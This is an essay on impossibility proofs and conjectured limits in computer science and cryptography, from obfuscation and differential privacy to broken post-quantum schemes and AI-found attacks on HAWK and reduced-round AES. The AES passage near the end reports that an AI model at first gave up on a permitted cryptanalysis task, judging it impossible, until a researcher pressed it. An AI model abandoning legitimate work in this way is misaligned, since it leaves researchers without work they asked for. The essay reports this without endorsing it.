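An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand its code. A company could use one to sell software without revealing how it works. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested publishing a scrambled encryption program with a secret key inside it, so that anyone could encrypt messages but only the owner of the key could decrypt them.

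*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) proved that no general obfuscator can meet the most natural standard, called a virtual black box. Under this standard, people must be able to learn, by running the program on inputs of their choice, anything they could feasibly learn from the scrambled code. The proof constructs a program whose code, however anyone rewrites it, reveals something that running the program does not. Rice's theorem had given some reason to hope for a virtual black box obfuscator, since it implies that no general method can determine what a program computes by analysing its code.

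Their construction starts with two random secret strings, α and β, each of which might be 128 bits long. It combines two smaller programs:

- C outputs β if its input is α, and a string of zeros for any other input.
- D takes the code of a program as input and runs that program on α. It outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. D gives up after a fixed number of steps, since the program might never stop.

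The combined program has a switch that selects C or D. A decoy version is identical except that its C always outputs zeros. People who can only run the program cannot give C to D, because they do not have C's code, so they would have to guess α from about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities to tell the two versions apart. People who have the code, even scrambled, can set the switch to C and feed the resulting program to D. D outputs 1 for the real program and, almost certainly, 0 for the decoy. Scrambling cannot prevent this, because the scrambled program must still do everything the original does.

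The full proof is harder because, when programs have a fixed input length, the scrambled code of C may be too long for D to take as input. Barak and colleagues solved this by having D supply α in encrypted form and perform operations on encrypted bits, so that a user can run C on α one logical step at a time without seeing α. For a stronger result, they assumed that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and built programs whose complete source code anyone can recover from any equivalent version.

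Barak et al. describe the counterexample in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* as "somewhat contrived", and few people would have a practical use for a program like it. The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for every program, but one might still work for most useful programs. Researchers have found ways to obfuscate programs that only check a password, under certain hardness assumptions. Goldwasser and Kalai, in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, argue that most programs of interest are unlikely to be obfuscatable, at least if the attacker may have additional information. The evidence is therefore mixed on how far the limit extends beyond contrived programs.

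Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation, which their proof does not rule out. It requires that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from. For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and another x² + 2x + 1. The scrambled code may reveal that the function is a square, but not which formula the programmer used. The specially built program does not defeat this standard, because the standard protects only what differs between equivalent programs, and every equivalent version of that program leaks its secret.

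Barak and colleagues proved that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator hides about as much as any other obfuscator could, even though its guarantee may seem too weak to be useful. Suppose another method turns a program P into a well-hidden version R. P and R compute the same function, so if we pad P to the length of R, the indistinguishability obfuscator must produce outputs for the two that nobody can tell apart. Its output for R cannot reveal more than R does, since anyone who has R could produce that output. Its output for P therefore hides about as much as R does.

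One could meet the weaker standard by searching for the alphabetically first program of a given size that computes the function, but the search would take exponential time. In 2013 Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate for an efficient method. According to Windows on Theory's *Hopes, Fears, and Software Obfuscation* (2016), this candidate set off an "obfuscation fever" in which cryptographers used the idea to settle many longstanding questions, but their understanding of the underlying hardness assumptions was still very incomplete. Other researchers broke several early candidates. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction that is secure under assumptions cryptographers had studied for much longer. Sahai had also co-authored the 2001 impossibility proof and the 2013 candidate.

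In theory, cryptographers can largely work around the 2001 theorem, because the weaker standard is enough for many of the things they wanted from obfuscation. But the 2020 construction, though it runs in polynomial time, is far too slow for ordinary software, so a company that wants to sell a program without revealing its method has gained much less. It can scramble the code with tools that offer no proof of security, or keep the program on its own servers and let customers send inputs. The second option provides a black box in the original sense, as long as nobody breaks into the server, but the customer never receives the program.

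### Learning nothing about a person

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should reveal nothing about any individual that one could not learn without it. Cynthia Dwork proved in 2006 that no useful database can guarantee this, because someone with the right outside knowledge could use what it reveals to learn a fact about an individual. In her example, somebody knows that a certain person is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that reveals this average lets them work out the person's height, even if it contains no data about that person.

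Claude Shannon proved that a cipher can meet a comparable standard when the secret key is as long as the message. This is possible because the intended reader has the key and the eavesdropper does not. With a database, the legitimate user and the snooper may be the same person.

Dwork's alternative, differential privacy, limits only what a person's own data can change. Let D₁ and D₂ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let M be a randomised method for answering questions. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

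Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

For ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one person's record raises the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%. A statistician can meet this standard when publishing the number of people with diabetes in a town by adding random noise that averages about 10 people in either direction. The noise hardly matters if the true number is 4,000, but it makes the figure for a single street useless. Each further question weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up.

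The change of standard led to a practical method, differential privacy, which the US Census Bureau used to protect the results of the 2020 census. Differential privacy does not prevent every harm that Dalenius's standard would have ruled out. For example, if a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise the premium of a smoker who never took part.

### What researchers use such proofs for

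In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) surveyed more than 100 results about networks of computers and found the same idea behind all of them, which Brcic and Yampolskiy call indistinguishability. The consensus proof uses this idea when the other computers cannot tell whether computer p is dead or slow.

Lynch thought the most obvious use of an impossibility proof was to show people when to stop looking for a method. She thought most system developers would keep trying anyway, because their goals are often flexible. They may, for example, accept a system that works with sufficiently high probability. The proof then helps them state more exactly what their system achieves. It can also prompt research into ways around the limit, as it did with Ben-Or's protocol.

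Lynch also valued these proofs because they force researchers to write down assumptions that engineers take for granted. She and two colleagues had proved that no protocol can deliver messages reliably over a channel that loses packets if it uses a limited number of packet labels. Their proof also assumed a limit on how many packets a message needs in the best case, which seemed a technicality. Other researchers then found a protocol that works if that limit is dropped, so the impossibility claim is false without the assumption. The protocol was of no practical use, however, because it needs more and more packets for each later message and so keeps getting slower.

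Without a proof, even specialists may be poor judges of what is possible. Lynch reports that her intuition about which way a result would go was wrong about half the time. She, Fischer and Paterson at first guessed wrongly that their consensus problem had a solution. She and her colleagues also tried to prove that n computers sharing one memory cell can take turns fairly only if the cell can hold at least n different values. While failing to prove this, they found a way to do it with about n/2. This is one researcher's recollection, and it concerns questions hard enough to be worth studying, so her record on easier questions was presumably better.

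By 1989, system designers were generally aware of the consensus theorem. One said "of course", because her experience with similar protocols had led her to expect it. Another group was surprised to learn that their system could not provide a guarantee they believed it did. They continued the project and used the theorem to clarify their claims about the system.

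## Conjectured limits on how fast problems can be solved

Lynch's record suggests that even a specialist's guess about an open question deserves caution. Many of the best-known limits on computing speed began as such guesses. Some later became theorems, some turned out to be false, and P ≠ NP is still open.

### Multiplying faster than at school

The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes n² single-digit multiplications. Andrei Kolmogorov, a leading Soviet mathematician, conjectured that every method needs a number of steps at least proportional to n². He felt that after thousands of years of multiplication somebody would have found a shortcut. The mathematician David Harvey calls this an "argument from ignorance" in The Conversation's *Multiplication of two numbers is easy, right?*

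Kolmogorov presented the conjecture at a Moscow seminar in the autumn of 1960. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, refuted it in less than a week while trying to prove it. *Multiplication is easier than you might think* quotes his recollection that he had planned to use an algorithm to derive a lower bound, but found that the algorithm needed only about n^1.585 steps. Kolmogorov was "very agitated", described the method at the next meeting, and ended the seminar.

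Karatsuba's trick works even on two-digit numbers. The product 23 × 54 equals 100 × (2 × 5) + 10 × (2 × 4 + 3 × 5) + (3 × 4), which contains four single-digit multiplications. But we need only the sum of the two middle products, and we can get it with one multiplication. Adding the digits of each number and multiplying the results gives (2 + 3) × (5 + 4) = 45, which is the sum of all four products. Subtracting 2 × 5 = 10 and 3 × 4 = 12 leaves 23 for the middle. The answer is 1,000 + 230 + 12 = 1,242, which took three multiplications instead of four.

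For longer numbers, we split each number into halves, treat the halves as digits, and apply the trick again to each of the three smaller products. If the numbers have n = 2ᵏ digits, we reach single digits after k halvings, with 3ᵏ multiplications instead of the school method's 4ᵏ = n². Since k = log₂ n, 3ᵏ equals n^(log₂ 3), or about n^1.585. For numbers with 1,024 digits, Karatsuba's method takes 59,049 single-digit multiplications and the school method takes 1,048,576.

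The extra additions do not change the exponent. Each halving triples the number of products and halves their length, so the work of addition grows by a factor of 3/2 per level. The total is therefore proportional to the work at the last level, which is again proportional to 3ᵏ. The overhead does matter for short numbers. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, Python uses the school method up to about 630 digits and Karatsuba's beyond that.

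In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a multiplication method that takes about n log n log log n steps. They conjectured that n log n was achievable and optimal, as *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026) recounts. Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven achieved n log n in 2019, and Scientific American reported in July 2026 that theorists still widely suspected it was the limit. OpenAI refuted this with a faster method in a preprint dated 23 September 2026. *What AI math is like* (2026) describes the new method as "galactic", meaning that it is faster only on numbers far too large for practical use. It therefore leaves the practical limit unchanged, unlike Karatsuba's method, which sped up ordinary software.

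### Two surprises about memory

In the 1980s complexity theorists also guessed wrong about what programs can do with very little memory. One kind of program reads its input bits one at a time, any number of times, but between readings stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. That number is the program's width. The obvious way to decide whether more than half of the input bits are 1s is to keep a running count, which takes more states as the input grows. The conventional wisdom was that no program of fixed width could do this efficiently, because a constant number of bits seemed unable to encode the number of 1s (Lipton 2010, *Guessing the Truth*).

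In 1986 David Barrington proved that width five is enough for this task and for everything that a circuit of logarithmic depth can compute. (The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output.) His programs work without counting. Each one is like a row of five cups with a ball under one of them, where the ball's position is the program's entire memory. Each instruction reads one bit and, depending on its value, rearranges the cups in one of two ways.

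Suppose that program P applies a rearrangement σ to the cups if some condition f is true and leaves them in place if f is false. Program Q does the same for a condition g with a rearrangement τ. Suppose we then run P, Q, P in reverse, and Q in reverse, in that order. If f is false, P does nothing in either direction, and the two runs of Q cancel. Likewise, the two runs of P cancel if g is false. If both conditions are true, the rearrangements need not cancel, because their order matters. For example, if σ moves the cups 1→2→3→4→5→1 and τ moves them 1→3→5→4→2→1, the combined effect is 1→3→2→5→4→1, so the four runs compute "f and g".

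The result is again a cycle through all five cups, so we can use it as a building block for the next gate. Each layer of the circuit makes the program at most about four times as long, so a circuit with depth proportional to log n gives a program of polynomial length. With four cups or fewer, the rearrangements start cancelling after a few layers, and the construction fails.

Lipton had worked hard to prove that such programs could not exist. In a comment on his own post *Surprises in Mathematics and Theory* (2009), he recalls that his group "never thought for a minute about an upper bound", meaning a program that works. Barrington succeeded after he decided to look for one.

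The other case concerned nondeterministic programs, which may guess and which answer yes if at least one series of guesses leads them to accept. With logarithmic memory, such a program can store only a few positions in its input. It can still confirm that a network of one-way links contains a route from point s to point t, by guessing the route link by link and remembering only the current point. Confirming that there is no route seemed much harder. The obvious evidence is a cut, which shows that s and t are separated, but a cut can be far too large to store, so most experts believed these programs could not do it.

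In 1987 Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently showed that a guessing program with little memory can confirm that a point t is unreachable from a point s by counting the points that are reachable. Suppose exactly 40 of 1,000 points are reachable from s, and the program has this count. It goes through the points in order, guesses which are reachable, and confirms each of those by guessing a route to it from s. If it confirms 40 points and t is not among them, t is unreachable. The program needs memory only for a few counters and the names of a few points.

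The program finds the number 40 in stages. Only s itself is reachable in zero steps, so the first count is 1. Once the program has the count of points reachable in at most k steps, it can take any point v, confirm all the counted points again, and check whether v is one of them or has a link from one of them. This settles whether v is reachable in at most k + 1 steps. Repeating this for every v gives the next count. The program doesn't keep the points in memory, so it has to find them again for each v. It can do this because the limit applies to memory, not time.

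In both cases, experts saw that the obvious method needed too much memory and inferred that every method would. Lipton's reasons for such mistakes include small or special cases, false analogies, a preference for a simpler world, and a lack of imagination.

### A proved limit on sorting

A proof can rule out even undiscovered methods, but only those of the kind it covers. Suppose a program must sort n different items and can only compare two at a time to see which is larger. The items may be in any of n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. A correct program therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is roughly n log₂ n. Three items have six possible orders, and two comparisons can distinguish only four, so three comparisons are necessary. For a million items, the minimum is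 about 18.5 million comparisons.

This bound will never be overturned, but radix sort avoids it by using the digits of the numbers instead of comparing the numbers with each other. To sort 32, 15, 12 and 35, we first put them into piles by their last digit and collect the piles in order, which gives 32, 12, 15, 35. We then repeat this with the first digit, keeping the existing order within each pile, and get 12, 15, 32, 35. A million six-digit numbers take six passes, or six million placements. The theorem is therefore a bypassed claim wherever the items have digits to read. The limit still applies in full when a program can only ask people which of two songs they prefer.

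### Limits and hopes in 2026

AI systems settled several long-standing conjectures in 2026, including some whose answers experts had guessed wrongly. One concerned how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid does slightly better, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, where C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and OpenAI reports that this was the prevailing belief for decades.

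In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements for infinitely many n in which the exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount. Nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. As with fixed-width programs, people had assumed that the best construction they knew was the best possible.

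The Hirsch conjecture was a hope rather than a feared limit. It concerns linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under constraints such as limited labour and materials. The permitted plans form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the best plan lies at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method looks for it by moving from corner to corner along the edges. In a 1957 letter to Dantzig, Warren Hirsch conjectured that a solid with n faces in d dimensions has a path of at most n − d edges between any two corners. For a cube, which has six faces in three dimensions, this limit is three edges, the length of the shortest path between opposite corners.

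Francisco Santos found a counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture in 2010. Experts had been divided. In a comment on Lipton's post, Gil Kalai recalled that many people believed the conjecture, many disbelieved it, and many did both. Santos's example left open a weaker version, which allows the path length to grow as a polynomial in the number of facets n and the dimension d. If that version is true, some rule for choosing edges might make the simplex method run in polynomial time in every case.

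On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, showing that some solids have corners so far apart that the simplex method needs more than polynomially many steps between them, whatever rule it follows. On the same day, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning one whose number of arithmetic steps is polynomial and does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls these the two big open problems in optimization. The disproof ruled out one possible route to such an algorithm, a simplex method that always takes polynomially many steps, but OpenAI's algorithm does not depend on that route.

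The new algorithm is not a clear case of experts being wrong. Leonid Khachiyan had shown in 1979 that linear programming is solvable in polynomial time, but his method takes more steps when the numbers have more digits. A reader's comment on *Surprising Results* (Gasarch, 2005) calls the question of whether a strongly polynomial algorithm exists "widely open", which is not a prediction either way.

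Experts were more confident, and wrong, about matrix multiplication, which combines two n-by-n tables of numbers into a third. The standard method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Strassen lowered the exponent to log₂ 7, about 2.81, with a trick like Karatsuba's that replaces eight multiplications with seven. The exponent cannot be less than 2, because a program has to write n² entries. According to Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), many theorists were extremely confident that it could get arbitrarily close to 2. In October OpenAI proved that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and in November it proved that no lower exponent is, so the limit is stricter than those theorists believed.

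The exponential time hypothesis is the conjecture closest to P versus NP. It concerns a problem with n on–off switches and a list of rules, each of which names a position for three switches and requires at least one of the three to be in its named position. The task is to decide whether some setting satisfies every rule. Trying all settings takes 2ⁿ attempts. Researchers had found faster methods, but all of them took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that any method must take time that grows at least as fast as cⁿ for some fixed c greater than 1.

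OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time as 2 raised to a power proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than n. Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive lower bounds for many other problems, and those bounds have lost their support. Xu (2026), in China Science Daily, reports that Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, joined the outside team trying to understand and verify the result. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team produced a clearer one.

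The refutation does not make any real puzzle easier to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The new running time is still much greater than any polynomial, so P ≠ NP remains possible.

### Why most experts still believe P ≠ NP

William Gasarch, the computer scientist who compiled *Surprising Results*, has polled researchers on P versus NP three times. The share who believed that the classes differ rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, according to *Guess Which Way?* (2024). Among those he counted as experts, it was 99% in 2019. All three polls predate the AI results of 2026. Lipton is among those who consider P = NP possible.

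A major reason for the consensus is that people in many fields have tried for decades and failed to find a polynomial-time algorithm for any of the thousands of known NP-complete problems, from timetabling to chip design. Kolmogorov reasoned similarly about multiplication, but the search there had been much less serious. Before computers, hardly anyone needed to multiply numbers with hundreds of digits, so few people had a reason to improve on the school method.

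However, majority opinion can change without a proof. Gasarch (2009), in *Are there any longstanding conjectures that ended up being false?*, recalls that in 1986 most people thought random choices let polynomial-time programs solve problems they otherwise could not. By 2009 most thought the opposite, and the question was still open. He also observed that most resolved conjectures had turned out to be true. His readers quickly supplied false ones, though, and lists of memorable cases are a poor way to estimate how often conjectures turn out to be true.

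It is more informative to ask what kind of evidence a conjecture has. In a comment on *Guessing the Truth*, the mathematician Terence Tao listed seven kinds of support that a conjecture can have before anyone proves it:

- Numerical evidence, provided that the data would look different if the conjecture were false. Tao considered ten trillion confirmed cases of the Riemann hypothesis only mild evidence, because exceptions might begin much further out.
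- Proofs of special cases, if those cases are representative. A proof in low dimensions says little about high ones.
- Proofs of similar conjectures, especially if they required new ideas.
- A list of known examples that nobody can extend. Tao called this thin evidence by itself, since people may simply lack imagination.
- Bold consequences that could easily have been false but hold wherever anyone can check them.
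- Attempts at disproof that keep failing in ways that suggest some hidden structure is blocking them.
- A broader conjecture that implies this one and has good support of its own.

Kolmogorov's conjecture was supported by little more than the fact that nobody had found a better method. The belief about unit distances also depended heavily on the lack of a better construction. P ≠ NP has more support. The proof of VP ≠ VNP, a similar conjecture, in November 2026 would count in its favour under Tao's criteria. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger claim about the same kind of problem, counts somewhat against it.

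### What a barrier rules out

Researchers have also proved that certain methods cannot settle P versus NP. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved the earliest of these barrier results in 1975. Their proof uses oracles, imaginary devices that answer any question of a certain kind in one step. A proof relativizes if it remains valid when every program may consult the same oracle. The halting proof relativizes because the contradiction is unchanged if H and Q both have access to an oracle.

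Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle with which P and NP are equal and another with which they differ. The first can solve any problem that requires only a polynomial amount of memory, which is so powerful that being able to guess doesn't let a machine solve any more problems in polynomial time. The second recognises secret strings. Checking a proposed string takes one question, but finding out whether any n-bit string is secret can take about 2ⁿ questions.

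A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would also apply to programs with the powerful oracle, for which the conclusion is false. A relativizing proof that P = NP would fail in the same way for programs with the secret strings. A proof in either direction must therefore include at least one step that does not relativize, but this is not evidence for either answer.

Some proof methods don't relativize. In 1990 researchers proved IP = PSPACE, which states that a checker with little time can verify the answer to any problem solvable in polynomial memory by questioning a powerful but untrustworthy prover. Oracles that make this statement false were already known, so no relativizing proof could have worked. Gasarch counts the theorem among the big surprises and notes that its proof did not relativize.

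In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier. They showed that a broad class of arguments, which they called natural proofs, cannot establish that NP-complete problems need very large circuits. Their theorem depends on a hardness assumption like those behind modern ciphers, so the barrier could disappear if that assumption is false.

Experts can also misjudge how far away a proof is. Aaronson had never expected a proof that matrix multiplication needs an exponent above 2 to be much easier than a proof that P ≠ NP. OpenAI's model proved the matrix multiplication result in November 2026, while P versus NP remained open.

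## Infeasibility claims in cryptography and security

Cryptographers depend on limits on computing speed, because a cipher protects a message only if reading it without the key takes too long. Security experts claim that nobody can break a particular cipher, but also that nobody can build a secure system that does what a customer or a government wants. Secrets leak if the experts are wrong about the cipher, and people may give up on something useful if they are wrong about the system.

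### Shannon's theorem and security levels

A cipher has perfect secrecy if an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the message's content from the scrambled text, however much computing power she has. The one-time pad achieves this. The sender writes the message in bits, takes a random key of the same length, and flips the message bits wherever the key has a 1. The message 0110 with the key 1011 becomes 1101. An eavesdropper who sees 1101 cannot rule out any four-bit message, because each of the 16 possible messages corresponds to exactly one key and all the keys are equally likely.

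In 1949 Shannon proved that a cipher with perfect secrecy needs a key at least as long as the message. Suppose an eavesdropper sees the four-bit ciphertext 1101. Perfect secrecy requires all 16 four-bit messages to remain possible, so for each message there must be a key that decrypts 1101 to it. Each key decrypts 1101 to only one message, so there must be at least 16 keys, and the key must be at least four bits long. The same argument applies to messages of any length. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte with perfect secrecy must first share a gigabyte of secret key, and they can never use it again. Soviet agencies reused some of their one-time pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages.

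Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as all the messages it protects. Long keys are impractical, so almost everyone accepts a lower standard, in which a short key protects many long messages against attackers with limited computing power. An attacker could in principle try every key, so calling such a cipher secure means that breaking it is infeasible, which rests on the assumption that some computational problem is hard.

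A cipher has a security level of n bits if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps. At 128 bits, a billion computers each trying a billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try every key. Each additional bit doubles the work. DES, the American cipher standard of 1977, had a 56-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

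The security level can be much lower than the length of the key. In RSA, a public-key system from 1977, anyone can encrypt a message with a published number, but decrypting it requires the two large primes whose product is that number. Factoring methods are much faster than trying every prime, so an 862-bit RSA key has a security level of only about 74 bits, according to John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored*. Current practice calls for keys of at least 2,048 bits (SciTechDaily). A security level also depends on the known attacks, so a better algorithm can suddenly lower it.

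### Forty quadrillion years

Martin Gardner's August 1977 column in Scientific American announced a $100 prize for decrypting a message protected by RSA-129, a 129-digit number. Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, had estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland decrypted the message after factoring RSA-129 in eight months with about 600 volunteers and 1,600 computers.

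Faster computers explain little of this error. Rivest's estimate already assumed a machine that could multiply two such large numbers in a billionth of a second, so 40 quadrillion years amounts to about 10³³ multiplications. The volunteers' computers carried out roughly 10¹⁷ instructions. The volunteers used the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in 1981, but the 1978 paper in which Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced RSA already contained a formula, based on a method by Richard Schroeppel, that gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations for RSA-129. At a million operations a second, one computer would need 19,000 years and 1,600 computers would need 12. Rivest's estimate was therefore far too high even for methods known within a year of its publication.

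The more general claim, that RSA is infeasible to break if the key is long enough, has held up against ordinary computers. Eric Lu factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026 (Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*), apparently without AI, according to Scientific American, but at 862 bits it is less than half the recommended key length. A large quantum computer could break RSA using an algorithm Peter Shor found in 1994, which factors in polynomial time. NIST started looking for replacements in 2016 because of this threat.

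### How often new ciphers fail

RSA-129 is only one case, and the best available count comes from *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023), which followed up all 69 complete submissions that NIST posted in 2017 for its post-quantum competition. The submissions were public-key systems that their designers believed would withstand both quantum and ordinary computers.

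Bernstein counted a submission as broken if somebody had publicly shown that its smallest proposed version was easier to break than AES-128. If it was unclear whether an attack met this test, he counted the submission as unbroken. AES-128 is the 128-bit-key version of the Advanced Encryption Standard, the cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic. NIST had made it the minimum security level for the competition and estimated that breaking it takes about 2¹⁴³ elementary logic operations.

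| Group of submissions | Number | Known to be broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in round one | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Selected by NIST for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken but not selected | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Many of these failures were severe. About 20 of the 33 attacks were fast enough to run on real computers, and one recovered Edon-K's secret in less than a minute. Others were marginal. EMBLEM, for example, fell about 7 bits short of the minimum. None of the attacks needed a quantum computer, even though the competition sought systems that could resist one.

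A year of public scrutiny exposed 21 weak submissions, but a quarter of the rest failed later. Bernstein tested the hypothesis that a scheme NIST selects has at least a 90% chance of being secure. If each of the 28 selected schemes had a 10% chance of failing, ten or more would fail in only about one in 4,000 competitions. A year of failed attacks by experts is therefore fairly weak evidence that a new cipher is secure, and the same may be true for claims that an AI system is safe.

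It is less clear why NIST's choices did worse than the submissions it passed over. NIST may have favoured fast systems with small safety margins, or selecting a scheme may have drawn attackers' attention to it. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would do this badly less than 1% of the time, but his calculation wrongly treats the failures as independent. One attack broke four of the ten selected schemes and another broke two, so the ten failures come from about six lines of attack.

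Bernstein is not neutral, since he co-designed several submissions and had gone to court to obtain NIST's records. However, he published his data and rules, and his rules favour the designers in doubtful cases. The true failure rate could be higher than his figures, because he could count only published attacks. The public record can lag far behind what attackers know, as it did with MD5, a 1992 method for computing short fingerprints of files. Its designer conjectured that finding two files with the same fingerprint would take 2⁶⁴ steps, and researchers publicly refuted this with a faster attack 12 years later. In 2012, analysts examining the spying program Flame found that its makers had exploited MD5 with a variant of the attack that was new to public researchers.

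### SIKE and Rainbow

In July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE, which grew out of a 2011 design, to the fourth round of its competition. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke a version meant to be as secure as AES-128 in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

SIKE's secret key is a path through a huge network of elliptic curves, which are curves whose points one can add together. Each party also publishes where its secret path sends certain points, so that both arrive at the same shared key. Castryck and Decru used these points and a theorem from 1997 to check guesses about the path one short stretch at a time. This takes far fewer attempts than guessing the whole path at once, just as a combination lock is easier to open if it clicks at every correct digit.

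Rainbow is a signature scheme, which lets people prove that a document comes from them. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and signing a document means solving them for values that depend on the document. The key's owner can do this by using a hidden layered structure in the equations. In 2022 Ward Beullens found that the layers made this structure much easier to uncover. His attack recovered a secret key in 53 hours on average on an ordinary laptop.

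The attackers exploited features that designers had added to make a scheme work or to make it more efficient, so the attacks did not discredit every related scheme. SQIsign also uses paths between elliptic curves but does not publish the extra points, and UOV resembles Rainbow without the layers. Both were among the nine additional signature schemes that NIST advanced to a third round in May 2026 (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2026).

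### HAWK

HAWK, another of the nine, failed within three months. It disguises a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the secret key undoes the disguise. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that anyone who found an additional symmetry of the grid could recover the key by searching a grid with about half as many dimensions, but they did not know of a usable symmetry.

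Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, found an attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert on lattices and mainly gave advice on organising the work. The attack reduced the number of steps needed to break HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. It takes less than four hours on a 96-core server.

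The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated number of logic operations needed to break HAWK-512, the smallest version meant for actual use, fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still more than anybody can perform. But that is far below the 2¹⁴³ needed to break AES-128, so HAWK would count as broken under Bernstein's test. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026, and the designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's process the next day. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the lost security but reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction.

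Léo Ducas, one of the method's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. The blog Cryptography Engineering points out that the successful attack required no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. The designers had invited researchers to look for weaknesses, but two rounds of expert review had missed this combination of tools.

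A claimed break can also be false. In June 2026 four researchers argued that an attacker could recover HAWK's secret key in polynomial time if four unproved assumptions held. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, spent two days implementing their attack with the help of AI models. The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a tiny version of the problem and in none of 51 when he doubled the dimension. One assumption turned out to be wrong, and the number of attempts needed appears to grow much faster than any polynomial.

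In Anthropic's work on AES, Mythos Preview at first gave up, on the grounds that AES is the most studied cipher of its kind and nothing easy was left to find. The researcher told it that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". After several more prompts, it found an attack on a weakened AES-128, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. Lipton's group had likewise never looked for the fixed-width programs that Barrington later found. In both cases, the belief that a task was impossible discouraged the search that would have refuted it.

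### What has held

The new attack on seven-round AES requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, so it is no threat to anyone. No one has published a practical attack on full AES since it became a standard in 2001. The best published attack on full AES-128 is only about four times faster than trying every key.

Cryptography Engineering suggests why ciphers like AES, in which both parties share a secret key, have done better than public-key systems. The designer of a shared-key cipher can mix the bits as messily as possible. A public-key system needs a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, except for the key's owner, who has a hidden shortcut. Few known problems have this property, and the structure behind the shortcut may also help an attacker. SIKE, Rainbow and HAWK all fit this explanation.

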